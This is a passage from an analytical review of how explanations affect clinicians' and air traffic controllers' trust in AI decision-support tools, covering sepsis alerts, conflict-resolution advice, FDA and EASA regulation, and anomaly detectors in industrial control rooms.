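The clinician confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives. Doctors can order treatment from the same page. At the clinicians' request, the developers set TREWS to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appears. This shortens the warning time but gives a doctor at the bedside something to verify.

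Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, tracked TREWS alerts at five hospitals for two years. The system screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised alerts in 31,591 of them. The researchers later identified 9,805 sepsis cases by applying criteria to the records, and TREWS had flagged 82% of these cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, including 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. Other decision-support systems typically have reported response rates of 6% to 45%, or need dedicated staff to handle the alerts.

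Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. This figure measures their agreement with TREWS after they had seen the alert. The later check of the records allows a stricter test. The counts marked "about" were calculated from the percentages in the preprint.

| Evaluated alerts | Sepsis in later check | No sepsis in later check | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
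| Not confirmed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |
| Share confirmed | 71% | about 25% | 38% |

Half of the confirmed alerts were for patients who did not have sepsis according to the later check. Treating 71% as *H* and 25% as *F* gives a *d′* of about 1.2, so clinicians could tell true alerts from false ones, though far from perfectly. Because they could also examine the patient, the starred readings may have added nothing. The later check could also be wrong, since sepsis has no definitive test.

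### Antibiotics, deaths and the stars

In Henry and colleagues' adjusted comparison of patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or never evaluated it. In a companion study published in 2022, Adams and colleagues linked prompt confirmation to lower mortality in hospital.

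Neither association shows that TREWS caused the benefit. A doctor who concludes that a patient has sepsis will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics, and might have reached that conclusion just as soon without the alert. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss alerts on evening and night shifts, and for patients who had sepsis without its key symptoms or who had other severe acute illnesses. Any of these circumstances could affect survival regardless of how the clinician responds to the alert. Researchers can adjust for factors in the medical record, but not for unrecorded observations that influence a doctor's decisions.

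The effect of the explanation is even harder to isolate, because the comparison is between patients whose clinicians responded differently, and the page included the starred list for all of them. The hospitals also introduced training, delayed alerts, order buttons and a support team along with the stars. To measure the effect of the stars, a hospital would have to hide them on a random selection of alerts.

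Henry and colleagues suggest that giving the context of an alert, rather than presenting it as a "black box", may have helped adoption. Interviews with TREWS users give some reason to doubt this.

### Trust from experience

Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at one of the hospitals, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. Competing demands left them little time to explore features such as the importance of each reading. None fully understood the machine learning behind the system, and some wrongly assumed it checked readings against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. They did not think understanding the logic of a particular alert would change their decisions.

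Clinicians described their relationship with TREWS as a partnership. It drew their attention to a patient or helped them decide whom to see first, but they made the diagnosis themselves. They trusted it because they had seen it work with different kinds of patient, because colleagues recommended it, and because they could ask its developers questions. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the doctor's own. In Lee and See's terms, this trust rests more on information about performance and purpose than about process.

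The interviews show that clinicians can come to trust a system without understanding it, but they do not show whether clinicians trust it to the right degree. Interviewees said that an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but would not sway them. However, people judge their own automation bias poorly, and several interviewees feared that others would stop assessing patients and simply follow the tool. The sample also came from a single hospital where adoption was unusually high.

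### Clinicians who want to know why

Some of the emergency doctors at Duke said they needed to know why the model had made its prediction. Users of CONCERN, a warning system for patients whose condition may be worsening, made similar requests. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 doctors, nurses and other clinicians at two Mass General Brigham hospitals who had used CONCERN for between one and six months.

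CONCERN shows a green, yellow or red circle for each patient. Clicking the circle opens a page with five categories of evidence and the weight of each in the prediction. Most of this evidence comes from nurses' record-keeping, such as the content of their notes and how often they write them or record vital signs. The developers chose this evidence because nurses document differently when they are worried about a patient.

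Many interviewees wanted to know which single reading had made CONCERN mark a patient yellow or red. When a model combines many signals, often no single reading is responsible, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that naming one as the cause would be inaccurate. When they asked how a user would judge CONCERN's accuracy, some interviewees said they would want to understand the tool better.

Knowing what data the model used helped one doctor recognise that a patient's yellow alert was a false alarm. Nurses had been documenting a great deal for reasons unrelated to deterioration. But the same knowledge led some nurses to change their documentation to try to make the score match their own concern. A model that learned from nurses' ordinary documentation may become less accurate when they start writing with the model in mind.

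Other CONCERN users wanted little detail because they treated the score as one piece of information among many. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the need for explanation may depend on how heavily a clinician relies on the system. The timing of the alert probably matters too, because a doctor who can't yet see anything wrong with a patient has more reason to ask what the model has detected. TREWS alerted doctors only once they could find signs of organ dysfunction themselves, whereas Sepsis Watch flagged patients who still looked well.

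### When two explanations disagree

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) examined how clinicians react when two post hoc methods explain the same prediction differently. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Each saw a prototype of a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score.

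The researchers presented two patients for whom the model's predictions were correct. Two different methods explained each prediction, each listing three main factors. For the first patient, one method gave the top rank to the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while the other left it out. For the second patient, both methods included the correct vital sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not trouble most of the clinicians. They said they would review the patient after an alert anyway, and three remarked that different reasons can lead to the same decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Three were more cautious, warning that ambiguous factors could confuse them. One of these three, a senior doctor, said that information out of context might make the doctor "less certain".

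Twelve of the 14 said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own reasoning. One doctor preferred a method because its factors matched what the doctor already believed about the patient. Judging an explanation this way tests whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

Rahman and colleagues chose only correct predictions, so their findings do not cover false alarms. If the model is wrong, two conflicting explanations might make the clinician suspect an error, or she might accept the one that makes the alert look reasonable.

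The study also distinguishes initial trust from trust over time. Explanations help clinicians who are new to a tool estimate whether it will be useful. Once they know its record, they need explanations less, especially if they are experienced clinicians. Junior staff may keep using explanations to learn how to interpret a patient's condition. The contrast between the TREWS and CONCERN interviews fits this account, since the people who asked for reasons had generally used their system for less time.

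Nobody in the Australian study used the tool over time. Each clinician gave one interview of 45 to 60 minutes about a desktop prototype, so they were predicting how their trust would develop. Eleven had used decision-support tools, none of them based on AI, and the other three still charted patients on paper. A long record of accuracy also doesn't show whether a particular alert rests on a faulty reading, and a nurse who has stopped looking at explanations would miss the error.

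### Whether explanations raise trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies, found by screening 778 articles, that measured the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. In five, explanations increased trust, particularly when they were clear, concise and relevant to clinical work. Three found no significant effect. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were.

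The five positive results are weaker than the count suggests. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten studies. One of the five did not report how many clinicians took part. Another surveyed 295 doctors in Taiwan and found only a correlation between how explainable they considered AI results and how inclined they said they were to trust them.

One of the studies that found no effect on trust shows why trust is an incomplete measure. Gaube and colleagues gave 223 doctors AI advice on X-rays, with or without marks on the image to explain it. The marks made emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate but no more confident in their diagnoses. The marks did not improve radiologists' accuracy or confidence.

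### Which explanations clinicians prefer

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared three types of explanation for a neural network that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The attribution scored each reading at each time for its contribution to the prediction. The counterfactual replaced several of the patient's readings with another patient's until the predicted risk fell below a threshold. The rule listed conditions that would probably keep the predicted risk high whatever the other readings were. In one example, these conditions included a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92.

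Thirty-nine nurses and doctors each reviewed five synthetic patients and saw all three explanations for every patient. They rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They also ranked the five readings they considered most important and could revise the ranking after each explanation.

| Average | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
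| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking of readings | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution scored highest on every measure, but its average of 0.54 was only about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". When the clinicians rated each type of explanation in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Nearly half wanted to see more than one type together, and about three-quarters preferred a short list of the main factors to a full one. Doctors considered explanations more important after seeing them, while nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that this is because nurses follow more fixed protocols, so an explanation can influence fewer of their decisions.

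Participants in a smaller German interview study had a similar preference. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 cardiovascular professionals three explanations of one prediction that a patient's heart failure would soon worsen: SHAP, a counterfactual and a rule. Most preferred SHAP because of its graph. The professionals found the rule too superficial but valued the counterfactual as a guide to action, although Haas and colleagues caution against reading treatment steps directly from it.

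These preferences are useful for designing a screen, but they do not show which explanation leads to better decisions. All five patients in Brown and colleagues' study were at high risk by design, and an expert clinician had checked that they appeared so. An explanation that increased trust in every alert, true or false, would therefore have scored well.

### Rejecting wrong advice

In an experiment summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, Naiseh and colleagues showed 41 doctors and pharmacists AI recommendations about chemotherapy prescriptions, some of them wrong, and compared four types of explanation with none. Participants were more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. They found counterfactuals and similar cases the easiest to understand, unlike Brown and colleagues' participants,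 so ease of understanding may depend on the task and the display.

Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who saw heatmaps of the areas behind a model's prediction made more accurate diagnoses than those who used the model without them, but overruled it less often when it was wrong. Both effects can occur if the model is usually right, as in the earlier example of the persuasive explanation.

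Sepsis alerts are usually wrong, which increases the harm from accepting more of them. The TREWS alerts that clinicians evaluated but did not confirm included about seven false alarms for each real case of sepsis. If a more persuasive display had led clinicians to confirm more of these alerts indiscriminately, most of the additional confirmations would have been mistakes.

### The FDA's test of independent review

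In the United States, whether decision-support software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some of this software from the legal definition of a device, as the page for the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the resulting division between "non-device" software, which is exempt, and "device" software, which the FDA regulates.

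To be exempt, software must meet several criteria, of which Criterion 4 concerns explanation. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

An urgent alert may leave no time for such a review. According to the CITI Program's summary, the FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails Criterion 4 for this reason. The FDA's 2022 guidance placed this restriction under Criterion 3, which covers software that supports a professional's decisions, and the January 2026 guidance moved it to Criterion 4. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall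 approach to time-critical software remains the same. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is, and that at least one passage in the 2026 guidance still ties time-critical use to Criterion 3.

Covington points out that the guidance does not specify when a decision becomes time-critical. However, one of its examples, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device. Sepsis Watch predicts only four hours ahead, and TREWS issues alerts only once organs show signs of failing, so by comparison both would probably count as devices, however good their explanations were.

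The experience at Johns Hopkins partly supports the FDA's reasoning. Clinicians there had little time to explore the importance of each reading. But they evaluated nearly half of the alerts after more than an hour or not at all, so they often lacked attention rather than time before a decision was due.

For software meant to stay exempt, the FDA recommends plain-language information that a hospital can study before any alert sounds. According to the CITI Program, this information should cover the intended patients, the required inputs, the data and methods behind the algorithm, the clinical validation results and the known limitations. The emergency doctor who asked whether TREWS had been validated on patients like the doctor's own could find the answer there. A hospital considering Epic's model could have learned from such a document that the developer had defined sepsis by billing codes.

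## Conflict advice in air traffic control

En-route air traffic controllers direct aircraft at cruising altitude. They normally keep each pair at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if their courses will bring them closer than both limits at once. A monitoring model can project the flight paths, warn of the conflict and propose a solution, such as turning one aircraft 15 degrees to the right. The controller then accepts the advice, changes it or ignores it.

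Controllers can usually see a conflict on their radar screens, whereas nurses may struggle to check whether a sepsis alarm is real. Controllers therefore need an explanation mainly to judge the proposed solution. MAHALO, ARTIMATION and TAPAS, three projects in the European air traffic research programme SESAR, studied such explanations with working controllers. Unlike most of the hospital studies, MAHALO and ARTIMATION included a control condition in which participants saw the model's advice without an explanation.

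### Little time and a plan of her own

Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other, each at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. If the controller spends 30 seconds reading an explanation, the aircraft come 8 miles closer. Delay also forces a sharper turn. An aircraft that turns 15 degrees needs about 3.4 minutes to move 7 miles off its original line. With half that time, it has to turn about 30 degrees. The controller also has to watch the rest of her sector.

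Most conflicts have several safe solutions, and controllers differ in which they prefer. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, cites a study across seven countries in which controllers broadly agreed on principles, such as moving as few aircraft as possible. The study also listed eleven things controllers would never do, such as relying on speed changes to resolve a conflict. An earlier project, MUFASA, found that controllers were more consistent with themselves than with one another.

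Unfamiliar advice therefore takes extra time to handle even when it is safe. Besides devising a solution, the controller has to process the advice and compare it with her own plan, according to MAHALO's official summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*. Experienced controllers in ARTIMATION gave another reason for refusing advice. A controller who adopts a plan that is not her own may be "out of the loop" and unable to recover quickly when something goes wrong.

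Strategic conformance is the match between a machine's apparent strategy and a person's own. MUFASA tested its effect by showing 16 controllers disguised replays of their own earlier solutions as if a machine had produced them. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that the controllers accepted the replays more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded faster.

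### MAHALO

In MAHALO, Westin and colleagues studied whether designers should make advice resemble the controller's own solutions, explain it better, or both. They ran one simulation in Italy and another in Sweden. On their first visit, controllers solved 36 conflicts without help. The researchers used recordings of these sessions to prepare advice, and the controllers returned four to six weeks later to respond to it.

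The project's reports give different numbers of participants. Westin and colleagues count 34 controllers but exclude two because of faulty data, so the results come from 32, with 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) gives 35 in the summary and 36 in the text, while *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) gives 36. The training data contain 1,296 solutions, exactly what 36 controllers would produce by solving 36 conflicts each, so perhaps 36 people came to the first session and 34 to the second.

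The advice was of three kinds:

- **Personal advice** followed the controller's own habits. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each controller, but they had too little data. They instead looked for consistent patterns in how she had solved repeated versions of the same conflict.
- **Group advice** came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions.
- **Optimised advice** came from an algorithm that used no controllers' solutions and tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

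Each kind of advice appeared with three levels of transparency. The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed heading. The second added a diagram of the speeds and headings available to the aircraft, with red marking those that would cause a conflict. The third also explained the solution in text and stated the target separation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two scenarios, one with aircraft crossing at 68 degrees and one at 134 degrees.

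Westin and colleagues expected more transparent displays to improve the controllers' responses, but found no significant main effect of transparency. If anything, responses tended to be worse with the more transparent displays. The kind of advice affected responses, but not consistently.

| Scenario | Advice with higher agreement | Advice rated more like the controller's own solution | Average change to the advised separation (nautical miles) |
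|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised | Optimised | Optimised 0.54, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
| Italy, 134° | No overall difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised | Personal and optimised | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group | Personal and group | Largest for optimised |

Acceptance followed a similar but weaker pattern. In the first Italian scenario, controllers generally accepted optimised advice as given but slightly adjusted the heading in personal and group advice. In the first Swedish scenario, they generally accepted personal advice as given. In the second, they accepted personal and group advice but often altered optimised advice.

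Workload differed between the kinds of advice only in the second Italian scenario (p = 0.044), where it rose as the advice moved away from the controller's own habits. The largest difference, between personal and optimised advice, was not significant on its own (p = 0.072). This scenario also had the only interaction between transparency and the kind of advice. As the display showed more information, agreement with group advice rose while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell.

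Ratings of understanding differed across the nine combinations in both Swedish scenarios, but no two combinations differed significantly from each other. There was also little room for improvement, since the middle half of Swedish ratings for personal advice already lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale when controllers saw only the line. A conflict between two aircraft may be too simple for an explanation to add much, so the study can't rule out a benefit in harder cases.

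### What "personal" advice measured

Controllers in the Italian study preferred the optimised advice to advice based on their own habits, which seems to contradict MUFASA. But they also rated the optimised advice as more like what they would have done. Westin and colleagues point out that they derived each piece of personal advice from only six solutions, and that most controllers had varied their choices across those six. The personal advice may therefore have matched the controllers poorly.

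The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy, it came 20 seconds into the scenario and proposed a turn of around 15 degrees, with a target separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles. In Sweden, it came after 96 to 114 seconds, with a target separation of more than 10 miles. The Italian version kept aircraft closer together than most controllers' personal advice did, and the Swedish version kept them farther apart.

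In all three scenarios where the kinds of advice differed overall, controllers agreed more with the advice that seemed closer to their own solution. This supports the idea of conformance better than a comparison based on the labels "personal" and "optimised" does. The evidence that similarity caused agreement is still weak, because controllers gave both ratings in the same pause and may have called advice similar because they liked it. Their actions also did not always match their ratings. In the first Swedish scenario, they rated optimised advice highly but, on average, changed its separation most.

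Westin and colleagues then split each group of controllers in half by how close their usual separation was to the one the optimised advice aimed for. With the fullest display in the second Italian scenario, the closer half changed the separation by a median of 0 miles and the other half by a median of 2.57 miles. In the equivalent Swedish case, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

They suggest that the fuller displays made the target separation easier to see, so controllers who wanted a different one noticed the mismatch and corrected it. If so, an explanation can work as intended and still lower acceptance. CORDIS makes the same point with a thought experiment in which a system gives poor advice, so transparency should reduce agreement with it.

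The split analysis is exploratory, with only nine controllers per half in Italy and seven in Sweden. Seven measures, three displays and four scenarios allow 84 comparisons. About four would be significant by chance alone. Westin and colleagues report eleven, one of them in the opposite direction. In one of the eleven, the closer half said they understood the fully explained advice better, although both halves saw the same diagram and text. Their ratings of understanding may partly have reflected agreement with the advice.

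### ARTIMATION

ARTIMATION tested explanations that showed alternatives to the proposed solution. Hurter and colleagues recruited 11 experts and 10 students in France. Their abstract reverses these two numbers, but the body of the paper, the preferences recorded in the interviews and the project's other reports all give 11 experts and 10 students. Most of the experts were instructors, and the students were about to leave training for their first control centre.

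The advice came from a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. The algorithm starts with many candidate sets of flight paths and scores each for the duration of any conflicts, the length of the routes and the number of turns. It keeps mostly the best candidates, combines and alters them, and repeats the process. Hurter and colleagues showed the result in three ways:

- **The black-box display** showed the chosen flight paths, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
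- **The heat map** added the paths the algorithm had explored. Green areas showed where an aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would cause a conflict.
- **The storyboard** showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution" for a controller who did not act at once.

Participants watched traffic for 45 seconds, studied the advice for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew their own solution and answered questions. They rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood how the advice had been generated.

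| Group | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Students | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The black box, the display with the least explanation, scored highest among both students and experts. When Hurter and colleagues combined the groups and added a question on whether the solution itself was easy to understand, the black box scored significantly higher than the storyboard (p = 0.030). It was also more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) and the storyboard (p < 0.001). Trust did not differ significantly between displays, but students trusted the advice more than experts did (p = 0.009).

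All 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred the black box. Three students chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Experts said the black box was simple and let them decide faster. It also resembled tools they already used, so familiarity may partly explain the preference. Participants complained that the heat map covered information on the radar screen and worried that reading the storyboard could distract a controller from other traffic.

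Students who liked the heat map said it left them free to devise their own solution. Controllers could also use it to account for things the algorithm had not considered, such as bad weather. Experts had also noticed that the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft, whereas they sometimes make small changes to several flights so that no single flight bears the whole delay.

Participants found advice most useful in conflicts between three or more aircraft, but found explanations less useful there because they took longer to read. Controllers may therefore have the least time to check advice when they most need it.

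The main weakness of the evidence is that it consists of ratings and interviews. Hurter and colleagues measured "task performance" by asking participants whether the tool would make them faster or more accurate, and they do not report whether participants drew better solutions with one display than with another. Participants also dealt with one conflict at a time and did not have to manage a sector.

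### Brain recordings and a contradiction

The ARTIMATION participants wore headsets that recorded their brain activity. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, used the recordings to compare the heat map with the black box. They calculated workload as

theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity towards the back.

Theta and alpha are slow brain rhythms. With greater mental effort, theta tends to rise at the front of the head and alpha to fall towards the back, so the ratio of theta to alpha goes up. A second index compares alpha activity on the two sides of the forehead and is meant to show whether a person is drawn to something or withdraws from it. Cartocci and colleagues treat it as a measure of acceptance.

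| Comparison of heat map with black box | Reported result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Workload from brain activity | Lower with the heat map | 0.034 |
| Acceptance from brain activity | Trend towards the heat map | 0.070 |
| Stated willingness to use | Higher with the heat map | 0.048 |
| Expected effect on work performance | No difference | 0.620 |

Experts and students did not differ significantly in how they responded to the heat map on any of these measures. Students were more willing than experts to use the tool (p = 0.002) and expected it to affect their work more (p < 0.001), whichever display they saw.

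The workload index was lower with the heat map, even though participants had said in interviews that it took longer to read. The choice of display accounts for less than 2% of all the variation in the index, most of which lies between individuals, but about a fifth of the variation within individuals. The lower reading could mean that the heat map made the conflict easier to understand, or that participants checked the advice less carefully. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on speed, accuracy or errors, which could have helped to separate these explanations.

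Hurter and colleagues report significantly higher willingness to use the black box, while Cartocci and colleagues report significantly higher willingness to use the heat map. These results contradict each other even though both papers describe the same 21 participants and combine the same two ratings, of whether participants wanted to keep using the tool and whether they liked its interface.

Cartocci and colleagues do not explain the reversal. In the interviews, 17 of the 21 participants preferred the black box, which supports the earlier result. The statistical test in the later paper shows that the two displays differed but not which scored higher, so the direction may have been coded wrongly. The project has published its data, and a reanalysis could settle the matter. Until then, the finding that heat maps make controllers more willing to use AI is not reliable.

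### Before, during or after the shift

TAPAS examined when explanations are useful. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues tested two systems with Spanish operational staff. One balanced traffic against capacity a day in advance, and the other handled conflicts up to ten minutes ahead.

The planning system gave each flight a delay and used a decision tree to imitate and explain the choices of its neural network. Planners could follow the calculation step by step. They said they would not consult that much detail during normal work, but that it would probably help in training and certification. They already trusted CASA, the European system that allocates delays, because it solved the problem, even though they could not see how it worked.

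For conflicts, Valle and colleagues left out explanations of the model's reasoning. The display listed the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, its severity and a ranking of possible actions. The controllers said this was enough and that, with so little time to act, more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding. They wanted to see one solution by default, with the option to look for others. They thought previewing a solution's effect would help more than an explanation of how the model had reached it.

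Valle and colleagues conclude that controllers need little explanation during live work and more in training. Once trainees understood the system's approach, they rarely looked at the explanations again. Trust came from reliable solutions and could disappear quickly after a bad failure. TREWS users similarly described learning to trust their sepsis alerts through experience.

Hurter and colleagues give similar advice and add that explanations could also be useful after the event. Reviewers could use them to work out why a system behaved unexpectedly, and instructors could use them in debriefings. Two participants warned that trainees who see AI solutions too early might copy them before developing their own strategies.

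Neither project tested these recommendations by giving explanations to some controllers in training and to others during work. TAPAS relied on observation, questionnaires and discussion, and its controllers did not all agree on how far to automate the task. The recommendations also work better for general questions about the model than for questions about a single odd piece of advice. A trainee can learn that the algorithm tends to recommend moving few aircraft, but training can't show in advance that a particular piece of advice will rest on an outdated flight plan.

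One compromise is to explain advice only when the controller disagrees with it. Fennedy and colleagues, cited by Cartocci and colleagues, found that controllers valued explanations for resolving such disagreements and documenting decisions, but often did not need them when the advice matched their expectations. The explanation should probably be short. Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that, under time pressure, it may be enough to state the separation the advice would achieve.

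### Acceptance without understanding

In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni and colleagues conclude from MAHALO that highly conforming advice with low transparency brings the greatest benefit. They call this combination "Confusing AI" because the system does the right thing but the controller does not know why. They argue that transparency is not required as long as the system does the right thing.

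This claim is stronger than the results support. MAHALO found no overall benefit from low transparency, and its personal advice was not always the most popular. More importantly, "the right thing" in the experiment meant what the controller preferred. None of the three kinds of advice was designed to be wrong, so the study could not show whether controllers would catch an error in advice that looked familiar.

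The argument for conformance is still good when several solutions are safe. If one controller prefers a separation of 7 miles and another prefers 10, both distances are above the limit, and fitting the advice to each controller may reduce efficiency only slightly. A controller who would have chosen the same turn can act sooner and spend less effort comparing the advice with her own plan. She can also take over more easily if the system fails, because she understands the plan, even if she does not understand the algorithm.

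A system that copies a controller's habits will also copy her mistakes. If she tends to overlook aircraft that will enter her sector a few minutes later, advice learned from her past solutions may send another aircraft towards one of them. The advice will look right to her because it is what she would have done. It will also look like a second opinion, although it only repeats her own judgement.

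Signal detection theory, described earlier, explains why acceptance rates alone cannot show whether controllers judge familiar advice better. Suppose a system gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 50 are unsafe. When the advice is unfamiliar, a controller accepts 70% of the safe cases and 40% of the unsafe ones. When it is familiar, she accepts 90% of the safe cases and 70% of the unsafe ones. She accepts 190 more safe solutions but also 15 more unsafe ones, and her ability to tell them apart is almost unchanged, with a *d′* of about 0.8 both times. To find out whether something like this happens, researchers would have to include familiar advice that is unsafe and unfamiliar advice that is safe.

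Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that designers optimise the solution rather than aim to imitate the controller, adjust it to the controller's preferences where this is safe, and have the system explain any departure from those preferences. They also want personalised systems tested against the same performance targets as other systems. The form of the advice can still narrow a controller's choices. CORDIS notes that MAHALO's advice always moved a single aircraft, which did not suit controllers who would have turned both aircraft slightly.

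### What EASA asks of explanations

EASA, the European aviation safety agency, has made its definition of explainability stricter since the version Theis and colleagues used in 2023. The version quoted by Cartocci and colleagues also requires the information to be reliable, at the right level of detail and given at the right time. A full explanation that arrives too late for the controller to use would therefore not meet the definition.

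EASA's guidance also distinguishes "development explainability", which concerns the algorithm, from "operational explainability" for frontline staff, according to the joint guidelines of MAHALO and ARTIMATION by Cocchioni and colleagues. An engineer may need to know which inputs drive a neural network's output, while the evidence from TAPAS suggests that a display of the proposed heading and the separation it would achieve could be enough for a controller.

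Cartocci and colleagues report that EASA treats transparency as a combination of explainability, traceability and open communication about a system's limitations. Traceability matters most after an incident, when investigators have to reconstruct what data the system used and what it advised. The explanation the controller saw at the time can help them, but it cannot replace the underlying data, especially if it left out most of the calculation to save time.

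These expectations are not yet binding. EASA sets out its thinking in a concept paper, which it updated in June 2026 to cover more kinds of AI and more advanced automation. In November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, and addresses explainability among other subjects.

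Public comment on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Aviation's own rules matter because the EU AI Act leaves civil aviation largely to sector legislation, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

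## Anomaly alarms in industrial control rooms

Power stations, mines and paper mills run day and night, while a few operators in a control room watch signals from hundreds of sensors. At Boxberg, a coal-fired power station in eastern Germany, four or five operators supervise a 900-megawatt unit in shifts of eight to twelve hours. They have little to do on a good shift, but when something goes wrong, they have to work out which part of the plant caused the problem and send a colleague to inspect it.

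Serious faults are rare, and the next one may be unlike any in the plant's records, so engineers often have too few examples to train a model on. They instead use anomaly detectors, which learn the plant's normal behavior and raise an alarm when readings deviate from it.

### How a detector learns normal behaviour

A common detector is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings from many sensors into a few numbers and then rebuilds the readings from those numbers. Engineers train it on data from normal operation. A few numbers cannot hold every reading separately, so the network has to use relationships between sensors, such as a pump's flow rising with its motor current. If a blocked pipe cuts the flow while the current stays high, the rebuilt readings no longer match the real ones, and this mismatch is called the reconstruction error.

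If *xᵢ* is the reading of sensor *i* and *x̂ᵢ* is the rebuilt reading, a simple anomaly score is

score = Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)².

Other detectors predict the next readings from earlier ones and use the prediction error in the same way. They can miss a slow drift because the earlier readings may already contain the fault.

Both types detect unfamiliar conditions, which may or may not be dangerous. A clogged mill, a start-up, a new grade of coal and a cyber-attack can all raise the anomaly score, and the operator has to find out which one did.

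### How the error can point to the wrong sensor

The anomaly score is a sum with one term per sensor, so dividing a sensor's term by the score gives that sensor's share of the error. This is a form of feature attribution, and it needs no separate method such as SHAP.

Suppose four sensors measure the temperature along a cooling-water pipe. In normal operation, their readings rise and fall together with the plant's load. The simplest autoencoder for this pipe stores one number, the average of the four readings, and reconstructs each reading as that average. If a cooler fails just upstream of sensor 1, water 4 degrees too hot reaches the sensors one after another.

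| Hot water has reached | Degrees above usual, sensors 1 to 4 | Each rebuilt as | Score | Shares of the error, sensors 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 12 | 75%, 8%, 8%, 8% |
| Sensors 1 and 2 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2 | 16 | 25% each |
| Sensors 1 to 3 | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3 | 12 | 8%, 8%, 8%, 75% |
| All four | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | – |

At first, the sensor next to the broken cooler accounts for the largest share of the error. By the third stage, sensor 4 accounts for three-quarters of the error, even though it is the only one with a normal reading. This happens because the average has risen to 3 degrees, and sensor 4 is now the furthest from it. When all four sensors are hot, the readings look like those of a plant under heavier load, so the anomaly score drops to zero although the cooler is still broken.

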